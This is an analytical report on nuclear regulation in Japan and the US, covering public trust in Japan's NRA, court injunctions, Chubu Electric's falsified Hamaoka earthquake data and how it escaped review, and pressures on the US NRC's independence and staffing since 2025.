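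Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura report a more consistent series of surveys in *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, which they ran for the Atomic Energy Society of Japan with the same method each time. Anxiety rose by about 20 points after the accident and did not fall in the following year. The share who wanted to stop using nuclear power, or to consider stopping, rose from 14 percent to about 50 percent. The NRA opened between the last two surveys, but by the last one it was only four months old and had not finished its new standards. The surveys' question about trust was about people who work in nuclear power generation, not the regulator.

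Nakagawa's survey is often the most damaging to the NRA, but its wording is the least suited to measuring trust in the agency. The question did not name the NRA, and someone who admired the agency might still have objected to leaving decisions to any single body, which would have been a sensible lesson to draw after 2011. Respondents also had no neutral option. In the same survey, almost nine in ten gave a negative answer about transparency. That month, Tanaka told reporters that the NRA's efforts had begun to restore public trust. The survey does not support his claim, but because it had only one round, it cannot rule out that trust had risen from a lower level.

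In 2020, nearly half of the respondents to the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization's national poll answered neither yes nor no when asked whether nuclear plants could be made safe. Respondents were more negative about emergency plans for communities around the plants, which 33 percent called inadequate and 11 percent called adequate. The NRA does not review those plans.

Trust in the bodies that manage nuclear power seems to have mattered more after the Fukushima accident. A study in *Risk Analysis* (Tsujikawa, Tsuchida and Shiotani 2016) compared online surveys of people in Aomori, Miyagi and Fukushima prefectures from November 2009 and October 2011. In the second survey, trust had a stronger influence on how risky people thought nuclear power was, while its perceived benefits had less influence on whether they accepted it. The surveys used separate samples, so the study could not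 track how individuals' views changed.

Support for restarting reactors has recovered more clearly than trust in the regulator. In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found 51 percent in favor and 42 percent opposed, the first majority in favor since the accident. The jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine is a simpler explanation for this than renewed trust in the regulator. Opinion was less favorable in Niigata, where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is located. In a prefectural survey in the autumn of 2025, about 60 percent of residents did not think the conditions for restarting the plant had been met, and nearly 70 percent were worried about TEPCO running it. Many may have accepted the NRA's judgment of the equipment but still distrusted the company.

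### Who says that a reactor is safe

The NRA avoids telling people that a reactor is safe. A draft policy written before the new rules took effect warned that Japan would fall back into the safety myth if people thought the regulator had to prove safety. Under the draft, the utility is responsible for safety, the NRA checks whether the plant meets the standards and explains what level of safety this achieves, and energy officials and local parties decide whether to restart it. When the NRA approved the Sendai plant in July 2014, Tanaka told reporters that it met the standards but he would not call it safe.

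The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) says only that a reactor meets its rules, which is more honest than the old guarantee of safety. However, Vivoda and Graetz note that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government had promised to restart reactors that the NRA deemed safe. A resident who asked whether the local plant was safe would hear from the government that the NRA had approved it, and from the NRA that it had only checked the rules, and could reasonably conclude that nobody was willing to take responsibility for the reactor.

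Japan also has no independent regulator that decides whether evacuation plans would work, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does before it licenses a plant. The NRA writes the guidelines, and the Cabinet Office helps municipalities with their plans. After the Fukushima accident, the NRA widened the planning zone around a plant to about 30 kilometers, which raised the number of municipalities that had to write evacuation plans from 45 to 136. In February 2015, Nakagawa surveyed 1,400 people in four areas around nuclear plants, and only a quarter knew about their local plan. In a newspaper survey for the tenth anniversary of the accident, more than 60 percent of respondents in Fukui, which has more commercial reactors than any other prefecture, doubted that evacuation plans were workable.

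The Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that the NRA protected its independence by keeping its distance from utilities. The foundation argues that if the NRA had debated utilities in public about how long the antiterrorism facilities would take to build, people could have judged both sides' competence and motives. This criticism may be too harsh, since the NRA publishes its discussions. The foundation's stronger point is that residents have few chances to question the regulator directly.

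### When courts overrule an approval

Courts have also stopped reactors that the NRA had approved. A Japanese judge can issue an injunction that takes effect at once, even while the utility appeals.

| Court and date | Plant | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui District Court, April 2015 | Takahama 3 and 4 | The NRA's standards were too lax | The same court lifted it in December 2015 |
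| Otsu District Court, March 2016 | Takahama 3 and 4 | The utility had not shown that the plant was safe enough | Osaka High Court lifted it in March 2017 |
| Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | Ikata 3 | Danger from the Aso volcano | The same court lifted it in September 2018 |
| Mito District Court, March 2021 | Tokai No. 2 | Inadequate evacuation plans | The utility appealed |

The Otsu ruling was the first to shut a reactor that was already running. In December 2020 the Osaka District Court went further in another case and canceled the NRA's approval of two reactors at Ohi, ruling that the agency had not properly considered how far the strongest earthquakes might exceed the average estimate. The state appealed.

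Judges usually know no more about reactors than the plant's neighbors do, so their rulings are poor evidence that the NRA made technical errors. Higher courts or later judges reversed most of the injunctions. But under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, the state must first show that its judgment was reasonable, because it holds the documents. Lawsuits therefore force the regulator and the utilities to explain their reasoning to people who do not already accept their assumptions.

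The Mito court ruled against the restart because of inadequate evacuation planning, although it found no serious fault in the NRA's technical review. About 940,000 people lived within 30 kilometers of the plant, and only 5 of the 14 municipalities there had evacuation plans. The NRA has no authority over evacuation planning, so a resident could agree with all its technical findings and still have good reason to oppose the restart.

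### Niigata's consent

A restart also depends on the consent of the host community, although no statute requires it. Utilities sign safety agreements with the host prefecture and municipality, and by custom they do not start a reactor if the governor objects. Al-Ghamdi, Turkistani and colleagues, in *The Policymaking Process to Restart Japanese Nuclear Power Plants*, concluded that local governments can block restarts. They also thought that the NRA could help build acceptance if opponents continued to see it as unbiased.

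The custom of seeking local consent before a restart gives some residents much more influence than others. Towns 25 kilometers from a plant must plan for evacuation but usually have no say in whether it restarts. Tokai No. 2 is an exception, because in 2018 its operator agreed to seek the consent of five neighboring cities as well as the host village.

Niigata Prefecture used its position to investigate the Fukushima accident. Governor Hirohiko Izumida refused to discuss restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until someone had properly explained the accident, and the prefecture's technical committee spent years questioning TEPCO, which led to the company's 2016 admission about the word "meltdown". The NRA also studied the accident, but its review of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa assessed whether the plant met the new standards. The prefecture gave residents a second examiner that answered to them and considered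 TEPCO's honesty as well as its equipment.

The final decision on the restart was less open. In 2025 campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a prefectural referendum, but the assembly rejected the proposal in April. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart in November and asked the assembly, instead of the voters, to confirm his decision, which it did on December 22. TEPCO had offered the prefecture 100 billion yen over ten years. Elected representatives made the decision after eight years of study, but the prefecture's own survey had just shown that most residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met.

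TEPCO restarted Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, its first reactor restart since the accident. It shut the reactor down the next day after an alarm sounded while workers were withdrawing control rods, and started it again in February.

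## The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA caught the rewritten rock descriptions at Tsuruga but missed Chubu Electric's falsification of earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant in the same years. The NRA accepted the results in 2023.

### The earthquake the plant must withstand

Hamaoka stands on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in the expected source area of a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea boundary between tectonic plates. The Independent's *Japan's 'most dangerous' nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reports that in 2003 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, later a member of the Diet commission, called it the country's most dangerous nuclear plant. Chubu shut the plant's reactors in 2011 at Prime Minister Kan's request, then applied for the NRA's review of Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

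The review starts with the standard seismic motion, the strongest shaking that an operator must show its plant can withstand. If this is set too low, even correct calculations for the pipes and buildings do little to show how they would survive a real earthquake. The standard is a set of simulated shaking records, or "waves". Units 1 to 4 had 25, according to slides that Chubu prepared for Shizuoka Prefecture in January 2024. The strongest peaked at 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and was estimated from an earthquake's size and distance. Another 23 came from computer models of how particular faults would break, and Chubu had manipulated the work behind these models.

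### The promised method

A fault model adds up the shaking from many small patches of a fault to simulate a large earthquake. Some details of the rupture are random, so every run gives a different wave. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it calculated 20 waves for each case, averaged them and used the wave closest to the average as the "representative wave". It measured closeness by comparing how strongly each wave would shake, in three directions, structures that sway at different speeds.

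Chubu's March 2026 report describes two ways its engineers departed from this. From 2012 at the latest, they worked from many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, then chose one set and presented only that one to the NRA.

The second method dates from 2018, when the NRA made the review stricter. Chubu had at first denied that a buried structure near the plant, now called the A-17 fault, was active, but conceded the point in 2016. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to evaluate an earthquake on A-17, because the fault was close and its rupture would spread toward the plant. The NRA also told Chubu to assume that earthquakes could start at depths shallower than 8 kilometers, and Chubu chose 5 kilometers.

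After that, none of the 100 sets produced a representative wave that suited the engineers. They put all 2,000 waves into a spreadsheet, picked out those that stayed within the design curve they had already set, and chose one. They then replaced other waves in its set until the chosen wave was the closest to the average. They expected severe results for earthquakes involving several faults at once, so they went straight to this method and allowed waves up to about 1.1 times the design curve. They also cleared the chosen waves with the staff who had to design the plant's equipment and buildings to withstand them.

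In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an analysis for the antinuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), Kamisawa (2026) offers as a guess that the engineers wanted to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal. The company's account of the spreadsheet supports this.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the peak shaking of simulated waves averages 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 150, so about two-thirds of the waves fall between 850 and 1,150. The average of 20 waves varies much less, with a standard deviation of 150 ÷ √20, or about 34. A set of 20 that hasn't been manipulated will therefore usually average between 930 and 1,070.

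If an engineer makes 100 sets and keeps the one with the lowest average, that average will typically fall about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at about 916. One of the 20 waves in that set will probably lie within about 10 units of the average, so the representative wave will also be near 916.

The second method lets the engineer choose a weaker wave. Among 2,000 waves, about 317 will be below 850, so the engineer can pick a wave at 850 and easily find 19 others, some weaker and some stronger, that also average 850.

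| How the engineer gets the set | Average of the set | Chance that one honest set averages this low | Is the representative wave closest to the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 20 random waves once | Usually 930 to 1,070 | | Yes |
| Keeps the lowest of 100 sets | About 916 | About 0.6% | Yes |
| Picks a wave at 850, then 19 to match | 850 | About 4 in a million | Yes |

The real calculations compared whole curves, not single peaks, and the engineers were looking for waves that fit the design curve, which were not necessarily the weakest available. This table therefore cannot show the size of the understatement at Hamaoka. In March 2026 the company itself did not know what results the promised method would have produced.

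### Why reviewing the file could not reveal it

An NRA reviewer who received the 916 set could recalculate the average and confirm that the company had chosen the closest wave. She could also rerun the model with the same random numbers and get the same 20 waves, since the agreed model really did produce them. The dishonesty was in picking this set out of 100, and she would never see the other 99. She also couldn't tell that 916 was too low, because the calculation would be her only evidence of the true average.

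She could have found out by generating her own waves. One new set would not have been enough, since two honestly generated sets often differ by 50 units, but the average of 100 new sets would have been within a few units of 1,000. A simpler safeguard would have been for the NRA to choose the random numbers, so that the company had nothing to select.

The volume of documents also gave Chubu an advantage. When the company later searched its Unit 4 application for similar misconduct, staff went through about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence, not counting the earthquake calculations. Reviewers with so much material have to rely on the applicant for a lot of it.

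The NRA judged the standard seismic motion broadly appropriate on September 29, 2023. The NRA's minutes of the meeting (2023) list the geologist Akira Ishiwatari with the agency's earthquake specialists. They met with managers and staff of Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department. The NRA had the right experts at the meeting, but they were examining evidence that this department had already selected.

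Shizuoka Prefecture's expert panel took up the same subject in January 2024. According to the panel's minutes, the chairman of its nuclear subcommittee thought that having experts discuss what Chubu was telling the NRA would help inform residents. But the panel was also working from the company's finished waves, so its review added little protection against this kind of fraud.

### From the tip to the admission

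In February 2025 someone told the NRA, through its whistleblower protection system, that Chubu might have used data different from what it had presented. The NRA's staff interviewed the informant and then held several meetings with the company, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026).

After the first meeting in May, staff told Chubu's president, Kingo Hayashi, that they could explain everything on technical grounds. The meetings continued until October 30, when the NRA insisted on seeing the originals of the company's instructions to its contractors and the contractors' reports. That request led the civil engineering department to tell the company's compliance office, less than four weeks later, that the reports showed many sets of waves and that it had no reasonable explanation. This had not come out in eight years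 of review meetings on earthquake shaking.

Chubu admitted the problem to the NRA on December 18, 2025, and to the public on January 5, 2026. The public learned of it about 11 months after the tip, compared with almost 26 months in the TEPCO case of 2000 to 2002. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the problem "a fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*).

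### From 105 cases to 208

The company's March report covered 225 cases in which it had selected a representative wave. Its investigators relied mostly on the contractors' reports.

| What the documents showed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company chose one set from many | 105 |
| The company chose the wave first and the other 19 afterwards | 3 |
| The company reused the random numbers of a related case | 40 |
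| The documents did not show which method the company used | 77 |

In interviews, employees had estimated that there were about 80 cases in the second row. The contractors' reports omitted the waves that the company had rejected, so the investigators could not reconstruct how it had chosen among the sets. The company had also instructed contractors by email and in meetings, without a formal specification, and kept no record of why it had picked a particular wave.

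Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a panel of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases. The panel could not judge the other 17 because too few documents survived. The first, second and fourth rows of the company's breakdown add up to only 185, so unless the panel reclassified some cases, it must have faulted at least 23 of the 40 that reused random numbers. The company had described this reuse as a way to keep related cases consistent. Reusing the numbers behind a handpicked wave would also have carried that choice into the next case.

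CNIC questioned the panel's neutrality because one member had worked for the NRA on lawsuits and later represented TEPCO. The objection was reasonable in January, before the panel had done anything, but the panel went on to report almost twice as many improper cases as the company had confirmed.

### Why warnings inside the company failed

People inside the civil engineering department had objected since August 2018, when someone pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company selected its waves. Others later questioned the second method and wanted the documents to describe what the company was really doing, but nobody changed them.

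Chubu's internal checks depended on managers who wanted the NRA's review finished. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that Chubu's review documents repeatedly lacked evidence, the company appointed an in-house expert from outside the earthquake team to check them. But no rule required the manager who approved a document to confirm that anyone had dealt with the expert's comments. The department's quality assurance staff also did not object to the missing work plan.

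Whistleblowers raised the matter more formally in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Satoru Katsuno, then president, heard in 2019 of the decision not to act. The panel did not conclude that he had readily agreed, but thought he should have been more careful, Jiji Press reported.

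The panel did not directly link Katsuno or Hayashi to the manipulation. However, ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the panel found top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for delays. The panel thought this might have pushed staff into wrongdoing. It also described a "unique justification theory" within the company, which shut out objections that stood in the way of a restart. An engineer who reported the problem internally was therefore asking people already under pressure to delay the restart further, which the informant avoided by going to the NRA.

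Takaaki Ishii, an economic journalist writing in the Sankei newspaper, thinks the press paid too little attention to the regulator's role. He notes that the panel found Chubu had considered the NRA's demands about rare, very large earthquakes unrealistic, and that it allowed for the view that regulators should weigh such demands against society's needs. This may well explain the engineers' motives, but it doesn't excuse them, because Chubu had already disputed the A-17 fault openly in the review and could have done the same with depth or probability. By rigging the waves, it kept both the NRA and the public from judging whether the demands were excessive.

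### Resignations and the improvement plan

On September 14, 2026, Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that Hayashi and Katsuno, by then the chairman, would resign at the end of the month. A senior adviser who was also a former president left too. The NRA's secretariat said that no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own fraud, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*. Any new review would start from the beginning. CNIC had wanted the NRA to reject the application at once, as it had rejected Tsuruga's, but Chubu avoided a formal refusal by withdrawing. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself.

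The industry ministry issued Chubu a business improvement order on November 6, only the fourth it had given a major utility under the electricity business law. The order also covered other scandals, including improper charges for decommissioning work on Units 1 and 2. Chubu submitted its plan on November 26. 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026), from a little-known news site, lists 36 measures, with an outside committee to check that the company carries them out. According to Jiji Press, the plan attributes the company's scandals to a shared habit of keeping to existing plans instead of correcting errors that staff discovered.

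Chubu also disciplined 13 people. According to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*, it asked two employees to resign and the former head of the civil engineering department to return half of two years' pay. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay. These penalties are light compared with the possible consequences of an earthquake that the plant was not built to withstand, although the plant has been shut throughout. The plan's promise to strengthen internal whistleblowing is more relevant to preventing a repeat, but the company had already received several good warnings. It needs someone independent of the restart to decide how to respond to such warnings.

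### What the NRA has changed

The NRA stopped the review, ordered Chubu to submit a report, and on January 26 began inspecting documents and interviewing staff at the company's headquarters. According to Japanese media reports cited by Xinhua on December 1, the NRA's secretariat has concluded that the company broke the safety rules and rated the case at the most serious of four levels. Officials expected a penalty by the end of the year.

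CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026) reports that in January the NRA had no plans to look for similar manipulation at other companies. The agency reasoned that operators have the main responsibility for safety, that its relationship with them is one of "trust, but verify", and that inspectors had seen no decline in safety culture at other companies. CNIC replied that inspectors had not seen one at Chubu either until the whistleblower came forward. That is a strong objection, since a successful fraud of this kind leaves the submitted file looking normal.

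CNIC wants operators to submit primary data, publish it, and name the people who did the calculations. This would help, but an operator could still choose which primary data to submit. The contractors' own reports left out the rejected waves. To prevent this, the NRA would need a log of every run, preferably straight from the contractor, or would have to run the model itself. Its success with the original contracts and reports in October 2025 suggests that even spot checks could deter companies, because staff could no longer count on the NRA seeing only the final documents.

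### Trust in the company and in the regulator

In January, Hayashi told the mayor of Omaezaki, the city that hosts the plant, that Chubu had lost residents' trust. In September he told Shizuoka's governor, Yasutomo Suzuki, "We've ended up betraying the trust of all of you in us" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Apologizes to Local Leaders over Data Fraud*). Hayashi's successor, Minoru Yasui, spent his first day in office visiting Omaezaki and two neighboring cities. Omaezaki's mayor said he had again urged the company to ensure safety and take account of residents' views. An official of the NRA's secretariat said the application could not be trusted and that nobody knew when the agency could trust the company.

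Newspapers disagreed about the remedy. The Yomiuri Shimbun, which supports restarts, wrote in *Misconduct at Hamaoka Nuclear Plant* (The Japan News, 2026) that utilities should stop aiming merely to pass the screening and work to regain public trust. The Mainichi and Chunichi newspapers questioned whether Chubu should stay in nuclear power at all.

These opinions come from officials and editors, and are weak evidence of what residents think of the NRA. Someone could credit the agency with following up the tip and refusing to accept the company's explanations, or blame it for initially approving the data. One reader who commented on Japan Today's report in the spring took the second view and reasonably asked, "what exactly are regulators evaluating?" A few comments on an English-language site can't substitute for a poll of Shizuoka residents.

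The Associated Press reported in September that the Japanese public remained divided over nuclear power and that acceptance had grown as fuel costs rose. It gave no figures for acceptance and did not report on trust in the NRA.

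## The independence of the US regulator since 2025

Since 2025 the NRC has had fewer staff, tighter deadlines and closer supervision from the White House. Its commissioners have also revised its inspection program to save staff and money. These changes came through a bipartisan law, two executive orders, a dismissal and a series of new rules.

### A law, two orders and a dismissal

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, under President Joe Biden. It required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The new statement describes the agency as enabling the safe and secure use of nuclear energy. Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, thanked two commissioners for the new statement in May 2026, according to EIN Presswire's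 *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*. One of them, David Wright, is a Republican, and the other, Bradley Crowell, is a Democrat.

Congress created the NRC to separate regulating reactors from promoting them, so the word "enabling" matters. An agency that enables safe reactors can still refuse an unsafe one, and the new wording is much weaker than the AEC's old duty to promote. But applicants can quote the new wording when they think a review is taking too long.

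In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to send their significant rules to the White House budget office for review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants more reactors built, objected that the reviewers had never examined NRC rules and had no expertise in them.

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which concerned only the NRC. Its opening section lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear energy could power (White House, *Executive Order 14300*, 2025). The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also called for staff cuts and a complete revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due by November 23, 2026.

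In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said he was given no cause, although the 1974 law that created the agency allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In January 2026, Trump made Ho Nieh chairman in place of Wright, which was an ordinary change because presidents choose the chairman from among the commissioners. Hanson's dismissal was out of the ordinary, and the remaining commissioners now have to consider that the President could fire them over a vote he dislikes.

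### What the new rules change

By mid-November 2026 the NRC had issued three final rules that affect who can check a safety claim.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22 | Evidence from government reactor projects | Applicants may reuse test data and analysis from the Departments of Energy and Defense |
| November 3 | Contested licensing hearings | Most hearings must finish within 18, 12 or 6 months |
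| November 17 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The committee reviews fewer subjects |

Nieh told senators in May that the NRC would examine the Energy Department's data but not repeat its tests. He did not directly answer questions about how the agency would judge whether the data were valid, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The rule drew nearly 140 distinct comments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that some data would be classified and that the Energy and Defense departments accepted different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still do its own review, and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed.

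The rule has a sensible purpose, because repeating a sound test wastes time. But the Energy Department promotes the demonstration reactors whose data it would supply. An NRC reviewer would therefore need to know which tests the department ran but left out, as the NRA's reviewers needed to know at Hamaoka.

The hearings rule matters most to people who live near a proposed reactor. Hearings used to start after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Now they start soon after the presiding officer accepts an objection, and the NRC's general counsel expects them to end before or at the same time as the staff's review (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). A local group may therefore have to finish its case before it can read the staff's conclusions. The NRC also no longer has to give the parties the staff's hearing file (National Law Review,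 *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

After public comments, the agency dropped plans to stop nonlawyers from representing groups and to make objectors argue the merits of their case before it was admitted. But even the slowest of the new tracks allows only 18 months in total, about as long as Daniel Ford's side spent challenging the emergency-cooling rules.

Under the November rule, the advisory committee of outside experts will no longer receive license renewal applications automatically, will stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, and will not consider emergency planning outside a plant. The NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. Nieh said the rule "focuses that expertise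 where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Halnon's support is some evidence in the rule's favor, but the executive order had already told the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum.

The largest rewrite was still a proposal that autumn. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page draft issued on July 1. In September, the agency proposed an overhaul of both oversight and licensing, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

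### The loss of experienced staff

Crowell told the Senate on May 13, 2026, that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, "including many senior executives and subject matter experts", and had hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). *Nuclear Power*, published that September by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports a net loss of about 500 people from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement.

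Defenders of the changes deny that this was a purge. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a partisan article, cites GAO figures that the staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477 and the agency let only four people go. It also quotes the GAO's finding that most of the officials and outsiders interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. This finding is the best evidence against alarm, but the NRC officials were judging their own agency, and half of the outsiders had hired former NRC staff.

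Retirements can do more harm than dismissals because they remove the longest-serving staff. Crowell said interns and fellows would replace them. The NRC still has far more expertise than NISA had, but the agency is losing some of the career specialists whom the Diet commission saw as the NRC's advantage.

The agency's budget request for the next fiscal year includes 2,606 full-time positions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The agency had fewer employees than that in June, so recruitment may limit staffing more than money does. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, giving $335,000 to 18 people.

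The White House also proposed cutting the inspector general's funding by 24 percent, which would make that office less able to tell the public about another mistake like the one at Davis-Besse.

### Fewer hours of inspection

In early 2026, NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 percent, according to an internal document cited in Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency*.

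| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
| Reactor safety | 30% |

The proposal did not affect the resident inspectors. In May, Capito said the commissioners had "re-baselined" the oversight and inspection programs and would save staff and money. She did not give the number of hours, so the cut they adopted may differ from the one proposed.

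Jeremy Groom, who was running the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the proposal in a video to staff. He argued that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning found few problems because operators already managed these areas well. Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, said that inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours a year since 2018 while performance had improved, and that the agency could adjust the hours again in response to safety performance.

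The weakness in this argument is that inspectors supply much of the evidence on performance. If inspectors find ten faults a year at a plant in 1,900 hours, and their findings fall in proportion to their time, a 40 percent cut to 1,140 hours would reduce the count to six even if the plant had not improved. An agency that took the lower number as a sign of better performance could then justify another cut. At Davis-Besse, good ratings similarly led to lighter inspection.

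An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to inspection hours to cause another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but thought inspectors would miss more. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said the reduction was not "evil" in itself but needed careful evaluation afterwards. Burns seems right, and that evaluation would be easier if the NRC had kept the old hours at a sample of plants for comparison.

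### The case for a faster regulator

Nieh told senators that "America urgently needs more energy due to artificial intelligence data centers and industrial growth." He promised a rigorous review of every application and said there would be "no rubber-stamping". In June, he told a conference that the NRC could not cut itself off from the needs of the country (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

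Capito said Congress wanted the agency to work "smarter, faster and cheaper" without compromising safety. She noted that the NRC had just completed its fastest renewal of a license beyond 60 years, in nearly half the time and at nearly half the cost that were normal two years earlier. She acknowledged that she had worried about unintended consequences and that the most important work was still to come.

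There is good evidence that reviews are faster. In September 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority received a construction permit for a small reactor after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. The earlier wave of applications suggests that more staff alone would not have produced quick decisions. The NRC grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

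The claim that standards have stayed the same is harder to test. A quick review may be efficient or careless, and a construction permit for an unbuilt reactor does not show which. The GAO said it was too soon to assess whether the new methods had made up for the lost staff. A separate GAO report, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations the GAO had called priorities in May 2025, some of which concerned advanced reactor licensing.

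Douglas Weaver, the newest NRC commissioner, describes the changes as more than a matter of speed. He thinks fifty years of technical progress may allow the agency to relax some of its large design margins, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. He may be correct, since engineers in the 1960s added margin partly to cover what they did not know. But residents would then need to judge whether the smaller margin is enough, and a promise that standards have not fallen would not help them.

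### The case against

Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, told CNN that a country needs an independent nuclear regulator and "the US doesn't have one now". She compared the situation to Japan before Fukushima, where the government had let the industry police itself. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC" by putting it under the White House and handing much of its authority to industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, links the pressure on the regulator to companies' demand for power for data centers. Nieh and the executive order also cite this demand, so the two sides agree on the source of much of the pressure but not on whether the NRC can withstand it.

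Macfarlane's comparison is too strong in one respect, because nobody has shown that the NRC colludes with operators as NISA did. Control by a president also differs from capture by an industry. The Kemeny Commission wanted the agency to answer more directly to the President, which Carter's advisers thought too political. The changes since 2025 give stronger grounds for the advisers' worry, because the President who now supervises the NRC has also set a goal of roughly quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

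The critics' case is stronger on incentives. Nieh told the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 that success meant "shovels in the ground", a measure by which a justified refusal counts as a failure. The agency's leaders cite approvals as their achievements, whereas the best evidence of the NRA's independence was its rejection of the Tsuruga application. If the NRC refused a reactor that the White House wanted, that would answer Macfarlane better than any statement about independence.

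Critics can also point to individuals' careers. Seth Cohen, a lawyer, came to the NRC with DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, and sat on the committee overseeing the rewrite of the NRC's rules. He left government in June 2026 and joined the board of Standard Nuclear, a fuel maker. Cohen says he had promised colleagues he would resign before doing anything that compromised safety, and that he wanted to cure a culture of cynicism. Even if he is sincere, residents cannot check his motives, which is why regulators usually have rules about such moves.

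The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's criticism is perhaps the most damaging because the group shares the government's goal. It complained that industry and other interested groups could not see the NRC's work on the new rules, as they could in past reforms, and argued that outside advice had kept earlier rules technically sound and maintained public trust.

### Restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1

These disputes began at Three Mile Island, where Constellation now plans to reopen Unit 1, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. The company expects to spend $1.6 billion and produce 835 megawatts from 2027. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years, and the Energy Department has lent the project $1 billion. According to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began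 decommissioning it. Palisades in Michigan should be the first, but its owner paused fuel loading in August when a fuel assembly tilted.

According to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), the NRC completed its review in September 2026 and found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. The Energy Department's financing office, which made the loan, took part in the review as a cooperating agency. This is a normal way to avoid reviewing a project twice, but skeptical neighbors will notice that a lender helped assess the effects of a project it had financed.

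An environmental finding does not establish that the reactor is safe to run. Constellation has also asked for an exemption and three license amendments so that it can run the reactor until April 2034, when the old license would have expired. The company still needs the NRC's approval before it loads fuel, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Lyman objects to restarts on the grounds that most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that time, while extreme weather is becoming more frequent and severe.

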